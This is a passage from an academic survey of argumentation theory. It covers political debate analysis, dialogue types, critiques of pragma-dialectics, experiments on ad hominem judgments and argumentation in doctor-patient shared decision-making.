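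5. The critic remains free to reject the accusation or to give up the other position instead of the criticism.

Cameron might have meant that Harman opposed cuts that hurt the poorest while her own party had planned such cuts. He then needed to show that Labour's £50 billion of cuts would have hurt the poorest too. He did not, so he failed the second condition. Or he might have meant that she opposed cuts in general while her party had planned some. Labour's plans do commit her to accepting some cuts, but she had never opposed all of them, so he failed the first condition and attacked a straw man after all. Mohammed adds that Cameron's vagueness made it hard to notice either fault.

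Under her conditions, if Harman had opposed all cuts, Cameron could fairly have asked Harman to reconcile this with Labour's plans, even if she had never spoken about them. If Labour had publicly dropped the plans after its defeat, the third condition would have protected Harman from that challenge. The party link did not entitle Cameron to distort what she had just said.

Mohammed also finds that Cameron broke the fifth condition, because his demand for an apology made it impossible for Harman to disown Labour's plans without seeming to admit that her party had left a mess and that she did not deserve to be taken seriously. This part of the analysis is less convincing, because giving up an earlier position is nearly always embarrassing for a politician. If embarrassment counted as a loss of freedom, hardly any accusation of inconsistency in Question Time would meet the condition.

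Mohammed returned to the problem in *Argumentation in Prime Minister’s Question Time* (2018), a book about when such replies restore coherence to a debate and when they silence a critic and obstruct accountability. Its concluding chapter treats Question Time as a "multi-layered" activity type.

### Prototypical argumentative patterns

Constraints can also favor combinations of moves, which van Eemeren calls prototypical argumentative patterns. Such a pattern combines a type of standpoint with an argument scheme and an argument structure. The scheme is the kind of link between a reason and a standpoint, such as cause and effect or comparison. The structure is how the reasons fit together. For example, two reasons may support a standpoint jointly, or one may support another.

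In a law-making debate, members have to decide on a proposal, so the typical standpoint is that Parliament should adopt or reject it. The obvious reason for adopting a law is that it will have good results. Arguing from good results is called pragmatic argumentation, and it invites critical questions about whether the law will really have those results, whether they are desirable, and whether there will be serious side effects. A speaker with only one turn has to deal with the most pressing question in advance, which adds another layer to the argument.

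Van Eemeren illustrates this with a speech that Carl Schlyter, a Swedish Green, gave in December 2011 in support of new rules for fruit juice labels. Schlyter had brought some juice cartons with him. Put in order, his argument runs as follows:

1. **Standpoint.** Parliament should adopt the proposed law.
2. **Two reasons that work together.** There is a problem with food labeling in Europe, and the law will solve it.
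3. **Support for the claim that there is a problem.** Many labels do not indicate the ingredients properly, and this misleads buyers.
4. **Examples of misleading labels.** A French carton shows cranberries, but the juice is mainly apple. A raspberry and blueberry juice from Sweden and Finland contains ten times as much apple as berries. Apple is also the main ingredient of a drink with strawberries and passion fruit on the carton, and of a "strawberry" drink on sale in six other countries.

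The setting helps to explain the fourth step. According to van Eemeren, speakers add examples when someone may doubt that a problem exists and no statistics are available. One example would rarely be enough in the European Parliament, because members have to show that a problem affects more than one country. Schlyter offered almost no support for the claim that the law would work, although an opponent would probably have attacked it.

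This imbalance seems to be common. Van Eemeren and Garssen report that supporters of a proposal mostly stress how desirable its results would be, while opponents question whether it will work or point to side effects. In a debate about dairy farming in February 2012, João Ferreira called it a fantasy that the proposal could guarantee milk producers fair prices, and predicted that it would strengthen the big retailers instead. Rapporteurs have another reason to emphasize benefits, because they need support from groups with different interests. When Renate Sommers presented new rules on food labels in July 2011, she promised consumers better information and the food industry less red tape.

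Much of this explanation would fit any legislature, because members of national parliaments also argue that a law will solve a problem and give examples. Only the spread of examples across countries seems specifically European, and a comparison with national debates could test whether it is.

More recent work looks at the style of a whole speech or text. Van Eemeren and Garssen define an argumentative style as a consistent way of choosing material, adapting to the audience and presenting the case. In a *detached* style, the arguer appears objective and reliable and leaves the audience to judge. In an *engaged* style, the arguer shows commitment to the cause and emphasizes what she and the audience have in common. Van Eemeren, Garssen and five colleagues looked for these styles in seven practices, including parliamentary debates, court judgments and peer-reviewed research papers.

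A style differs from a pattern of argument. Van Eemeren and Garssen classify a 2019 election advertisement by the Dutch Party for Freedom as engaged throughout, although it only criticized a rival party. They also expect to find mixtures of styles. Herranz García's speech about the hens looks like one, because it moves from production figures to an appeal that "we need to support" the farmers. The two categories are therefore only a rough beginning, and van Eemeren and Garssen acknowledge that an adequate classification does not yet exist.

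### How common and how persuasive?

Parliaments publish large collections of transcripts, but these studies examine only a few passages closely. Van Eemeren and Garssen's 2012 study quotes eight speeches from two European debates, and their 2013 study quotes six speeches from five. Both make claims about what most speakers do without giving counts. Mohammed's five conditions come with a detailed analysis of a single exchange. Close reading can establish that a move occurs and explain why it would be useful, but it can't establish how often members make it.

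Van Eemeren accepts this limit. He calls a pattern "prototypical" if it suits the point and constraints of a practice, whether or not it is frequent, and "stereotypical" if it is relatively frequent. He says researchers would have to find stereotypical patterns by counting in representative collections of texts. The distinction is sensible, but it makes claims about prototypical patterns hard to refute, because an analyst only has to find a pattern in a handful of speeches and think of a reason it would be useful there.

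Transcripts also do not show whether an argument persuaded anyone. Votes in the European Parliament are little help, because in most political groups well over 80% of members support the group's line. Many of Schlyter's colleagues might have voted the same way if he had not brought his cartons.

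## Does the setting change the standard or only how it is applied?

Pragma-dialecticians can accept that Cameron may hold Harman to Labour's plans and still keep the general rule against straw men. Another view is that Parliament has its own rule about whose views a critic may attack. Harman has to answer for the plans either way, but the choice affects how we judge institutions. If the rules are general, an arguer can follow every convention of a practice and still argue unreasonably. That couldn't happen if every practice had its own rules, because following them would be all that reasonableness requires.

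### Two accounts of a good argument

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe let the rules vary with the type of dialogue. In their account, each type has its own goal, and a good argument contributes to the goal of its dialogue. Wagemans (2020) lists their six types in *Institutionalized argumentative reasonableness*. The last column of the table adds an everyday example of each.

| Type of dialogue | Goal | Example |
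|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Resolve or clarify an issue | Sally and John argue about the barking dog |
| Inquiry | Prove or disprove a hypothesis | Two engineers look for the cause of a leak |
| Negotiation | Reach a settlement both sides can live with | A buyer and a seller haggle over a piano |
| Information-seeking | Exchange information | A traveler asks a clerk about trains |
| Deliberation | Decide on the best available course of action | A family chooses a school |
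| Eristic | Reveal a deeper basis of conflict | Two partners have a row |

Walton regards threats as typical of negotiation but highly fallacious in a persuasion dialogue. On this account, the piano buyer may threaten to leave the shop, but the scientist commits a fallacy if she uses the same threat to protect her statistics. Walton would say she has made an illicit *dialectical shift*, a change from one type of dialogue to another. Her colleague never agreed to bargain, and bargaining blocks the goal of their original discussion. He may not notice the fallacy, because her threat would be acceptable in a negotiation.

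Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007), in *The Contextuality of Fallacies*, agree that nobody can identify a fallacy without considering its setting. But they hold that the rules of critical discussion are general, and perhaps universal, and that only the criteria for deciding whether a move breaks a rule vary between activity types.

This is how they explain the difference between citing a law code in court and citing it in a political debate. In both settings, an arguer who appeals to an authority must do so correctly. A lawyer can do this by citing the relevant article of a law code, since the court has to apply it. A politician who cites the same article in a debate about repealing it has given no reason to keep it, because the merits of the law are in dispute. Other criteria, such as quoting the code accurately, hold everywhere.

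### Objections to dialogue types

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser's main objection is that a dialogue type mixes description with norms. Walton and Krabbe call their types normative models that "are not meant to be descriptive". Yet they also say that everyday discussions can mix several types, and Walton supports the idea of shifts between types with fieldwork in which students noticed a classroom discussion turning into a personal chat. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser ask how Walton knows, for example, that people in a quarrel aim to hit out at and humiliate each other. If he knows it from observation, it describes what people do in quarrels, not what they ought to do, and if he stipulates it, he needs to justify it.

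The quarrel is an awkward case for Walton and Krabbe. If a good argument is one that serves the goal of the dialogue, the most wounding insult might be the best argument in a quarrel. They seem reluctant to accept this conclusion. They write that an outrageous fallacy may be the most successful technique in an eristic discussion, but they still call it a fallacy, which suggests they are judging it by a standard from outside the quarrel. They also describe the critical discussion as the most fundamental context for analyzing fallacies.

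Pragma-dialecticians don't condemn the insult as a fallacy either. Van Eemeren, Garssen and Meuffels (2009), in *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness*, hold that the rules generally don't apply to quarrels, so calling a move in a quarrel a fallacy is meaningless. Their general rules therefore cover only exchanges that an analyst can sensibly treat as attempts to resolve a difference of opinion. One might still condemn the insult on ethical grounds.

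Another objection is that dialogue types are hard to identify. To judge a shift, an analyst has to know which type of dialogue the speakers began with and which one they moved to. Walton and Krabbe's writings partly answer this objection. They say that classifying an exchange may take a good deal of evidence from the text and its context, and Walton adds that the analyst should judge the shift by the goals of the original dialogue. This is a fair answer to the practical difficulty, which pragma-dialecticians also face because they have to identify the activity type before they can choose criteria.

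Conversations that belong to two activity types at once remain a problem. A separating couple may bargain over the furniture while arguing about who paid for it. Careful reading can show that they are doing both, but not whether one of them is allowed to threaten to keep the sofa. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser therefore regard this as a conceptual problem that more evidence cannot solve.

They also point out that someone accused of a fallacy can always claim that she was proposing a different kind of dialogue. Walton has two conditions that should rule out this excuse: the other person must agree to the shift, and the new dialogue must not block the goal of the old one. But he also accepts an example in which one of two cyclists changes the type of dialogue on her own initiative, so agreement can't be strictly necessary. Whether a shift is acceptable then depends mostly on the second condition.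 The scientist's threat is wrong simply because it obstructs the discussion of her statistics. Calling it a shift may explain why her colleague was fooled, but it adds little to that reason.

### A test for institutional conventions

Van Eemeren and Houtlosser's position has its own gap, because institutions not only supply criteria but also give people rights and duties, some of which conflict with the rules of a critical discussion. Snoeck Henkemans and Wagemans (2014), in *Reasonableness In Context*, offer a procedure for handling these conflicts.

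It relies on a distinction between criteria, which are conventions of the form "X counts as Y in this context", and rules, which are conventions about what people must, may or must not do.

The procedure also uses the *higher-order conditions*, which are the states of mind, abilities and outside circumstances that a critical discussion presupposes. People can follow its rules only if they are willing and able to argue reasonably and have suitable surroundings, including freedom of speech and the absence of violence. An institution may be able to make up for a missing condition.

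An analyst can then proceed as follows:

1. **Decide whether the convention is a criterion or a rule.** If it is a criterion, use it to apply the general rule, which stays as it is. The convention that a party's plans count as its members' commitments belongs here.
2. **If it is a rule, compare it with the rules of critical discussion.** If they agree, there is no conflict to resolve.
3. **If they conflict, ask whether the convention makes up for a missing higher-order condition.** If it does, a move that follows the convention can be reasonable even though it departs from the general rule. Snoeck Henkemans and Wagemans give the example of a doctor's duty to justify treatments that the patient has not questioned, which makes up for the patient's lack of expertise.
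4. **If the convention serves only some other institutional aim, judge the move by the general rule.** A deadline for appeals gives the winner of a lawsuit certainty, but it also ends the duty to defend a standpoint. Relying on it is legally defensible and, as a contribution to a critical discussion, unreasonable.

Snoeck Henkemans and Wagemans accept that a court may test a claim only as fully as its other aims allow, even if fuller testing is conceivable, so the last verdict is not a case for abolishing deadlines. They object only to calling such a limit reasonable because the institution needs it. In their view, this confuses reasonableness with institutional efficacy.

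It can be hard to decide what a convention is for. The limits on speaking in the European Parliament, for example, have two parts. Sharing out the time among the political groups keeps the largest from crowding out the rest, so it arguably makes up for unequal power. Allowing most members only one turn keeps the debate short, but it also prevents them from answering later criticism. An analyst who treated the limits as a single convention could defend either approving or rejecting them. It is better to judge the two parts separately and approve only the sharing of time. Separating them also makes sense of the later "Blue Card" procedure, which allowed more criticism without giving up the timetable.

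In 2020 Wagemans took the stricter position that an evaluator can never make an exception to the general rules on the grounds that an institution prescribes a move, and he listed the doctor's duty alongside the deadline for appeals. The 2014 version is more convincing, because a patient who knows too little to ask for reasons still needs them, and a doctor who volunteers them improves the test of the standpoint.

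Wagemans was responding to Menno Reijven, who wants analysts to judge a move twice, once as an argument and once for its fit with the institution. An appeal to the deadline would fail as an argument but fit the institution. Wagemans is not troubled by this split, but he has a deeper worry about the general rules. He argues that the critical discussion is an idealized version of philosophical and scientific discussion. If so, calling a move in court a fallacy judges it by another practice's goal, which is close to what Walton means by a shift. Wagemans tentatively concludes that the two accounts may give the same results.

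They could agree about everything that happens in a case and differ only over which verdict to call "reasonable". But one reason to keep the word for testing claims on their merits is that, as Wagemans himself notes, good arguments usually promote an institution's aims too. A court that convicted people on untested accusations would be quick but unjust. This reason is weaker in bargaining, where a piano buyer and seller can make a deal that suits both without agreeing on what the piano is worth.

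### Siegel's limit on contextualism

Someone might go further than Walton and say that no standard of argument holds everywhere. The philosopher Harvey Siegel calls the view that an argument's quality depends on its context *contextualism*. Siegel (2014), in *Argumentative Norms*, argues that a thoroughgoing version of it defeats itself. His argument has five steps:

1. A thoroughgoing contextualist claims that every norm for judging arguments has force only within some context.
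2. She offers this as a better general account than her opponent's, so she needs a good argument for it.
3. By her own account, the norms that make her argument good have force only within some context.
4. In a context with different norms, her argument may be bad and an argument for the opposite view may be good. She has no neutral way of choosing between the two sets of norms.
5. She therefore cannot show that her account is better in general. To do that, she would need an argument whose quality did not depend on context, and there can be no such argument if her account is true.

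She could try to escape at the second step by giving up the claim to a better general account and claiming only that her argument is good by the norms of philosophy. Siegel would answer that she then has no reply to a contrary argument from a context with other norms. He is right, though this may not worry someone who only wanted to convince other philosophers. But she would no longer be entitled to tell physicists or lawyers that they are wrong to think their standards hold everywhere.

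Moderate contextualists say that some norms apply only in some contexts, but the reasons they offer are meant to hold in all contexts, so they do not make the claim in the first step. For example, someone can argue that criminal courts should demand stronger proof than civil courts because a wrongful conviction is so serious. A scientist can assess that argument as well as a judge can.

Siegel finds that prominent theorists still make some claims meant to hold in every setting. Stephen Toulmin held that the merits of an argument depend on its field, but he presented this as true in every field. Walton does not suggest that his theory of dialogue types is justified only in some types of dialogue, and van Eemeren has general rules and some general criteria. Walton and van Eemeren can both accept Siegel's argument, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

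In a later exchange with Bart Garssen, Siegel (2024) distinguishes arguments as sets of propositions from argumentation as a social activity, and he treats the propositional sense as primary. This distinction can make the dispute seem less sharp, because a setting can change which arguments people may use without changing how strongly the premises support the conclusion. For example, hearsay may support a conclusion equally well at a dinner table and in a courtroom, even if only the court has to exclude it.

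### Popa's charge of circularity

Defenders of general rules have to show that these rules are more than one tradition's preferences. Eugen Octav Popa doubts that they can. *Criticism without Fundamental Principles* (Popa, 2016) examines pragma-dialecticians' main justification, which they call *problem validity*. Rules have problem validity if they do the job theorists designed them to do.

The rules are meant to resolve differences of opinion on the merits. But pragma-dialecticians equate resolving a difference on the merits with resolving it reasonably, and they define reasonableness by the rules. Popa concludes that the rules were bound to pass any test of whether they serve this purpose.

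Van Eemeren and Grootendorst had suggested testing the rules independently by checking whether they exclude the many fallacies scholars had identified long before pragma-dialectics existed. Popa rejects this test because pragma-dialecticians redefined "fallacy" as a hindrance to resolving a dispute in a critical discussion, gave old fallacies new definitions and added new fallacies, such as declaring a standpoint beyond criticism. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst also wrote that failing to account for a traditional fallacy would not automatically count against their theory.

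So the old list cannot serve as a strict test. But the reasoning is less circular than Popa suggests. We can explain what is wrong with Sally's threat to harm John's dog without mentioning a rule. The threat would silence him whether or not the dog barks, so the outcome would no longer depend on the evidence. This gives "on the merits" some meaning independent of the rules. The same defense works for the ban on straw men, since refuting a claim that nobody made leaves the real one untested. It works less well for the rule about who should argue first, because either order can lead to a full test.

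Popa sees a similar problem with criteria. In an earlier conference version, *Normative Argumentation Theory Without Fundamental Principles* (2016), he considers the rule that people may not prevent each other from advancing standpoints. To apply it, an analyst needs a criterion for "preventing", such as describing the other person as unworthy to take part. That description needs its own criterion, and so on, so the analyst must either stop at an arbitrary point or argue in a circle. If this is a problem, Walton has it too, because he would need a criterion for what contributes to a goal. More probably it shows that criteria never replace judgment, since people apply traffic rules sensibly without an endless series of definitions.

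Popa's point about higher-order conditions is more damaging. Suppose a critic finds an exchange in which everyone followed the rules and the result was still unreasonable. Defenders can reply that the participants were not willing or able to argue reasonably, or that their circumstances were not free and equal. Popa argues that this reply makes the critic's task almost impossible. Snoeck Henkemans and Wagemans's procedure carries a related risk. Since some condition is nearly always missing, an analyst could excuse almost any convention by claiming that it compensates for something. The analyst should have to say which condition is missing and how the convention compensates for it.

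Popa would rather do without fundamental rules. He treats all ideals of good argument as traditions of equal value and looks for cases that create problems within each one. In one of his cases, a speaker tries to stop someone from misrepresenting an opponent's view. Either the speaker succeeds and breaks the rule that protects the freedom to speak, or he fails and the other person breaks the rule against straw men.

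In *Commentary on E. Popa's "Normative Argumentation Theory Without Fundamental Principles"*, Patterson (2016) accepts the charge of circularity and sees promise in the method, but observes that Popa has not yet explained where the normative force of criticism comes from. The gap is serious because Popa says that finding such cases helps people improve a tradition, yet if all traditions have equal value, it is unclear what makes the revised one better.

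### How people rate personal attacks

A rule also needs some acceptance among the people who argue, which pragma-dialecticians call *conventional validity*. They tested it in the experiment with 92 pupils described in the opening section. The personal attacks in the experiment were *direct* (on the speaker's knowledge or honesty), *indirect* (alleging a hidden interest) or *"you too"* (alleging inconsistency), and each kind appeared in four domestic, four political and four scientific dialogues.

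"You too" attacks averaged 4.45 on the seven-point scale across all settings, slightly on the reasonable side. *The Conventional Validity Of The Pragma-Dialectical Freedom Rule* (2002) gives their average in scientific discussions as 3.66, which implies about 4.8 for the other two settings together. It also reports a smaller repeat in which 24 people rated 24 dialogues. The last column below is calculated from the scientific and overall averages.

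| Kind of attack | Scientific | Domestic and political combined |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.96 | 3.5 |
| Indirect | 2.69 | 3.9 |
| "You too" | 3.25 | 4.1 |

The raters were stricter about every kind of attack in the scientific setting. The evidence for a difference between the other two settings is weaker. *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* reports a difference in the original experiment, but the 2002 overview of six Dutch studies finds none.

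According to van Eemeren and colleagues, the researchers varied the setting only to rule out other explanations, such as politeness, and not to learn whether standards change. Political and scientific discussions are both formal, so people who mainly objected to rudeness should have rated attacks alike in both. In the repeat, participants also explained some of their ratings. The researchers could interpret only 170 of the 288 answers. Of those, 86% concerned the quality of the argument, while 11% concerned politeness.

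Spanish participants showed a different pattern, rating attacks at 3.07 in scientific discussions, 3.27 at home and 4.27 in politics. The researchers suspect that Spaniards are more careful about politeness among friends and relatives. Whatever the cause, how strictly people judge attacks in a given setting evidently depends partly on where they live.

These ratings show whether people accept a rule and how firmly they hold to it in different settings. *The (Un)Reasonableness Of Ad Hominem Fallacies* notes that they cannot establish problem validity. They also don't show which of the two accounts is correct. Walton could say that the pupils adjusted their standard to the goal of each discussion. Pragma-dialecticians, who class all the attacks as fallacies, even those at the breakfast table, could say that people enforce the rule more strictly where a discussion is closer to the ideal.

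Some of the leniency may have nothing to do with the setting. *Fallacies and Judgments of Reasonableness* discusses an example in which someone relies on the authority of Berthell, a radiation researcher whose findings other experts dispute. Mentioning the dispute is a fair way to question that argument, even though it concerns her personally. *The disguised 'abusive ad hominem' empirically investigated* reports two experiments in which people judged direct attacks less harshly when the attacks looked like this kind of question. This leniency depends on the argument that the attack answers, which can be the same at home and in a laboratory.

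A better comparison would use identical dialogues and change only the announced setting. If the ratings still differed, the setting would be responsible. Researchers would then have to ask the raters whether they thought personal attacks were allowed at home or that the remark did not count as an attack there. The first answer would fit Walton's account better, and the second would better fit van Eemeren and Houtlosser's.

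## Medical consultation: when one party knows far more

A patient who has never heard of a treatment can't ask why her doctor left it out. A duty to give reasons only on request works well enough when two neighbors argue about a barking dog, because both are familiar with the noise. In a medical consultation, it would protect only the patients who know what to ask. Doctors therefore have duties that people in ordinary arguments do not.

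### What a consultation is for

Pilgram (2009) argued in *Argumentation in doctor-patient interaction* that analysts should treat the medical consultation as an activity type. Patients do not always accept medical advice at once, especially if it means changing how they live, and doctors can then argue for it. In *Institutional constraints on strategic maneuvering in shared decision medical decision making* (2012), Snoeck Henkemans and Mohammed compare the aim of such a consultation with that of a critical discussion. They describe the consultation's aim as finding the treatment that best fits both the medical evidence and the patient's goals and values. This makes the doctor an *advisor*, a speaker whose task is to help listeners make decisions that serve their own aims.

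Suppose that Sally, the neighbor who complained about the dog, sees a surgeon about a painful knee. *Sharing a medical decision* (Engelsma, 2023) summarizes an influential account that divides the conversation into three stages. Sally and the surgeon first exchange information. The surgeon explains the problem and the possible treatments, and Sally describes her daily life and worries. They then deliberate about the treatments, and finally they decide. These stages roughly match the opening, argumentation and concluding stages of a critical discussion. The confrontation stage is harder to find, because Sally may arrive with no standpoint and show her doubts only by failing to agree.

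Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they treat her. Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans (2018), in *A pragma-dialectical perspective on obstacles to shared decision-making*, list what doctors must explain to obtain it: the health problem, the proposed treatment and its expected results, its risks and benefits, and the alternatives. Shaw, Hughes and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities for shared decision-making about major surgery with high-risk patients*, report that a landmark 2015 court case in the United Kingdom put the emphasis on what a patient would reasonably want or need to know.

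Many doctors and researchers now aim for more than the patient's consent. In *shared decision-making*, the doctor and the patient both say which treatment they prefer and try to agree on one. In the *informed* model, the doctor supplies the facts and the patient decides alone. Neither model suits an emergency that leaves no time to talk, or a patient who is unconscious and has nobody to speak for her.

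### Reasons nobody has asked for

Thomas Goodnight connected the problem of informed consent with pragma-dialectics in 2006, and other theorists have since worked out what doctors have to prove. On the analysis that Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans use, if Sally's surgeon recommends a new knee, he has to show that the operation, given its effects and risks, can be expected to benefit her, and that it would benefit her more than the relevant alternatives, including no treatment. According to Snoeck Henkemans and Mohammed, he must discuss all the medical options even if she questions none of them.

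Unlike the doctor, John has no duty to raise objections to his own view of the dog with Sally. The doctor's extra duty makes up for the patient's lack of expertise. By discussing physiotherapy unprompted, for example, the surgeon supplies the criticism that a better-informed patient would have made.

Sally knows things the surgeon doesn't, such as how much her knee hurts and whether she would rather walk further or avoid a long recovery. Doctors therefore also have to find out what matters to the patient, another duty missing from the model of a critical discussion.

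These duties have limits. Pilgram (2025), in *Shared decision-making and argumentation*, treats lack of time as a problem that better arguing can't solve. Doctors need longer appointments, or decision aids (some now built with AI) that patients can use beforehand. People can also follow the rules of discussion and still get the facts wrong. Pilgram points out that two people who both believe vaccines cause autism could, without breaking any rule, agree that people should refuse vaccination. She relies on doctors' medical training to make this unlikely.

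Consultations also depart from the model in that the patient makes the final decision. Sally might find the surgeon's arguments convincing and still refuse the operation out of fear. Pilgram writes that such a refusal would be a fallacy in a critical discussion, where people must withdraw their doubts about a standpoint once the other side has successfully defended it. In shared decision-making it is acceptable, and she considers this a fundamental difference between the two ideals.

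The conflict may be smaller than that. Sally can concede that an operation is the best treatment for her knee and still decline it. She would be unreasonable only if she kept disputing the surgeon's case after he had answered all her doubts. Consent is permission to do something to her body, and losing an argument does not oblige her to give it. Her fear may also be a reason against the operation, since the best treatment for her depends partly on what she can bear.

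### Steering the patient

Doctors who recommend a treatment usually think it is the right one, but they may also have personal, institutional or even commercial reasons for preferring it. Because they lead the conversation and know more than the patient, they can steer it in several ways.

A doctor can appeal to his own authority. Pilgram examined a Dutch example in *A Doctor's Argumentation By Authority As A Strategic Manoeuvre* (2010). A pediatrician told the parents of a small boy with asthma that he was not worried about the boy's diet, because the boy had grown well. The mother answered that other people kept telling her different things and that she no longer knew what to do. He suggested that next time she just tell them she had been to the pediatrician. He added that he had studied for this and reminded her that the boy was growing perfectly.

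On Pilgram's reading, the mother was indirectly doubting the pediatrician as well as his advice, so it made sense for him to mention his training. An appeal to authority is sound only if the speaker really has the authority, that authority covers the subject under discussion, and both parties accept such appeals in principle. A doctor meets the first condition by having the right qualifications. The pediatrician had them, and he also gave the parents a reason they could check with a tape measure.

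The appeal derails when a doctor claims support he doesn't have or uses his authority to avoid giving reasons. Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans discuss the sentence "We are in favor of hospitalization". If the doctor has not consulted any colleagues, the "we" is a fallacious appeal to authority. It also discourages questions, because a patient who objects seems to be contradicting the whole medical profession. It is also easy to overlook the condition that the doctor must be an authority on the subject being discussed. Sally's surgeon is an authority on how often new knees fail, but he can't know from his training whether less pain is worth a long recovery to her.

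Doctors can also steer a patient by choosing which options to mention. Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans take two examples from interviews with people who had pancreatic cancer. One woman recalled doctors telling her that if the cancer had not spread, she would "go for the big one", a nine-hour operation. Nobody asked whether she wanted it. Another patient said that the possibility of refusing chemotherapy never came up, though he thought he would have been stupid to refuse.

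To argue reasonably here, the doctor must present every available and clinically approved option, including no treatment, together with the main risks, before the patient decides. Doctors may leave out a remedy that does not work, but they must not leave out non-treatment merely because they assume that nobody would want it. Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans add that the chemotherapy patient's doctors should have mentioned non-treatment, if only to explain why chemotherapy was better. Both examples rely on what patients remembered, so the doctors may have said more than the interviews suggest. Pilgram also notes that doctors sometimes omit treatments that insurance does not cover or that no nearby hospital offers. This is hard to defend if the doctor does not tell the patient, who might be willing to pay or travel.

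A doctor can also present his recommendation as the patient's own choice. One way is to ask only when treatment should start, as if the patient had already agreed to it. If Sally's surgeon asks whether she would prefer the operation in March or April, she can choose the month but not whether to have the operation. His question breaks the rule against treating a premise as agreed when it isn't. Presenting a recommendation as the patient's choice is sound if she could really choose differently and has what she needs to do so. An orthopedic surgeon recorded by Shaw and colleagues told a man with a painful knee replacement, "It's your decision". He offered to help the man work out what felt right, and explained that the outcome was uncertain and that a bigger operation would mean a longer recovery and a risk of complications. The man left with a plan for further tests and no operation.

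### What recordings show

*Communication practices that encourage and constrain shared decision making in health‐care encounters* (Land, Parry and Seymour, 2017) reviews 28 publications, found by searching nine databases, that closely analyze recorded conversations in English between patients and health professionals. The settings range from family doctors' offices to intensive care.

In 27 of the 28 publications, professionals put forward a single course of action. Only six described them offering several options from the start, and one of those six mentioned it only as a side point. Professionals can also list several options in a way that recommends one. One psychiatrist announced three choices, dismissed the first two and then presented the third. In a study of 15 meetings in an intensive care unit, doctors "shaded" their presentation in six, meaning that they left options out or strongly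 indicated which one they preferred.

Patients have several ways of resisting. The table gives the number of publications that describe each kind of resistance and each response to it.

| Who | What they do | Example | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient or relative | Withholds agreement | Stays silent or answers weakly | 9, and 12 more implicitly |
| Patient or relative | Raises questions or concerns | Questions the diagnosis | 6 |
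| Patient or relative | Argues for something else | Asks for two of three scheduled vaccinations | 5 |
| Professional | Keeps pressing the same proposal | Answers the concern, or ignores it | 8 |
| Professional | Changes the proposal | Lets the patient work up to the full dose | 5 |
| Professional | Leaves the decision open | Waits until a family agrees about a ventilator | 4 |

These figures show how many publications describe a practice, not how often it happens. Some of the publications also use the same recordings. Three, for instance, draw on the same 14 orthopedic surgeons and 121 patients.

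The first row matters most for judging doctors. In these recordings, a patient's silence often halted the conversation, because everyone treated the patient's agreement as necessary for moving on. Sometimes patients were only waiting to be sure what the doctor meant. A doctor who takes silence for consent may miss a doubt the patient hasn't yet voiced. "Okay" can also be ambiguous. Land and colleagues report that patients routinely accept a treatment with a firm "Okay", but Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans suspect that the woman facing the nine-hour operation sometimes said it only to show she was listening. Readers can't tell from a written account, because the difference may lie in her tone of voice.

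In three of the eight publications about professionals who kept pressing, the professionals did not address the patient's concern. Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans quote a harsher case, in which the mother of a boy with Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, asked why he needed another endoscopy when a scan had already shown the inflammation. The doctor gave one reason. When she asked again, he told her that his clinic did the procedure on every adolescent with suspected Crohn's, "unless you want to find another clinic". Pilgram and Snoeck Henkemans call this a threat and therefore an *ad baculum* fallacy. Telling a parent about a clinic's policy may be fair, but here the doctor used it to stop her questions.

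Resistance can also influence a treatment decision without improving it. Two publications from one research program describe doctors who diagnosed children with viral infections and then prescribed antibiotics, which do not work against viruses, because the parents resisted other treatment.

How much patients can influence a decision also depends on what is wrong with them. Shaw and colleagues filmed 21 consultations with 16 patients in three UK hospitals between June 2019 and January 2020. All the patients were over 60 and at high risk of complications from major surgery. The researchers also interviewed patients and clinicians, and they distinguished three kinds of consultation:

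- **Resolution-focused.** Seven patients, mostly with heart disease, had a condition that they and their surgeons saw as a threat to life. Surgeons informed them about the risks, but nearly everyone treated surgery as the obvious answer if the patient was fit enough.
- **Evaluative.** Seven patients, including all five with hip or knee problems, discussed whether surgery would improve their lives or make them worse. Of those five, two chose surgery and three decided to wait or have more tests.
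- **Deliberative.** A few patients with bowel disease talked through a range of options in light of their other illnesses and their preferences.

Even in the first group, surgeons mentioned alternatives. One told a man with bowel cancer that there was "the option of doing nothing". That satisfies the duty to mention non-treatment, but a bare mention gives the patient little to weigh. Some patients did not want much choice. In a focus group, a heart patient compared being asked to choose to a taxi driver asking him which route to take, when the driver was supposed to know.

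Hughes, Stephens and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical context and communication in shared decision-making about major surgery*, analyzed the same 442 minutes of video. They conclude that the surgeons' authority gave patients opportunities to share decisions, for example when a surgeon presented an operation as life-enhancing rather than life-saving. This is plausible, but with 16 patients it is hard to separate how surgeons presented the problem from what the problem was, since the condition limits how a surgeon can present it. A bad knee, for example, can hardly be presented as a threat to life.

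Most patients brought someone with them, and recent work has begun to include these companions. Pilgram reports that she and Lotte van Poppel distinguished 12 situations that can arise when a third person joins the discussion. A companion may side with the patient, support the doctor or defend a third view. The companion may also know something the patient doesn't, such as whether he snores or forgets his pills. When the patient is too ill or too shy to question the doctor's reasoning, a companion can help test it by asking questions.

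Training might help doctors argue better. In *Building bridges between doctors and patients*, Zanini, Sarzi-Puttini and colleagues (2015) tried out an eight-hour course in Italy with 17 specialists who treated chronic pain and had been in practice for 27 years on average. After five hours of lectures on the structure of arguments, fallacies and persuasion, the doctors spent three hours in role-play with difficult patients. In one scenario the patient had good reasons for disagreeing, and the teachers stressed that a discussion can properly end with the doctor accepting the patient's view.

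Before the course, about half the doctors reported disagreeing with patients over a diagnosis or treatment roughly once a week or more. They felt least confident when a patient disputed the diagnosis, rating themselves 4.73 on a scale from 1 (totally confident) to 10 (not at all confident). Afterward, all of them found the course relevant, new and applicable in principle. In interviews two months later, several described using what they had learned, but one said that busy doctors forget it without follow-up. The doctors had volunteered, and the interviewer was one of their teachers. The pilot provides no evidence on whether the doctors argued better afterward, because nobody recorded their consultations or asked their patients.

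### May a doctor try to persuade?

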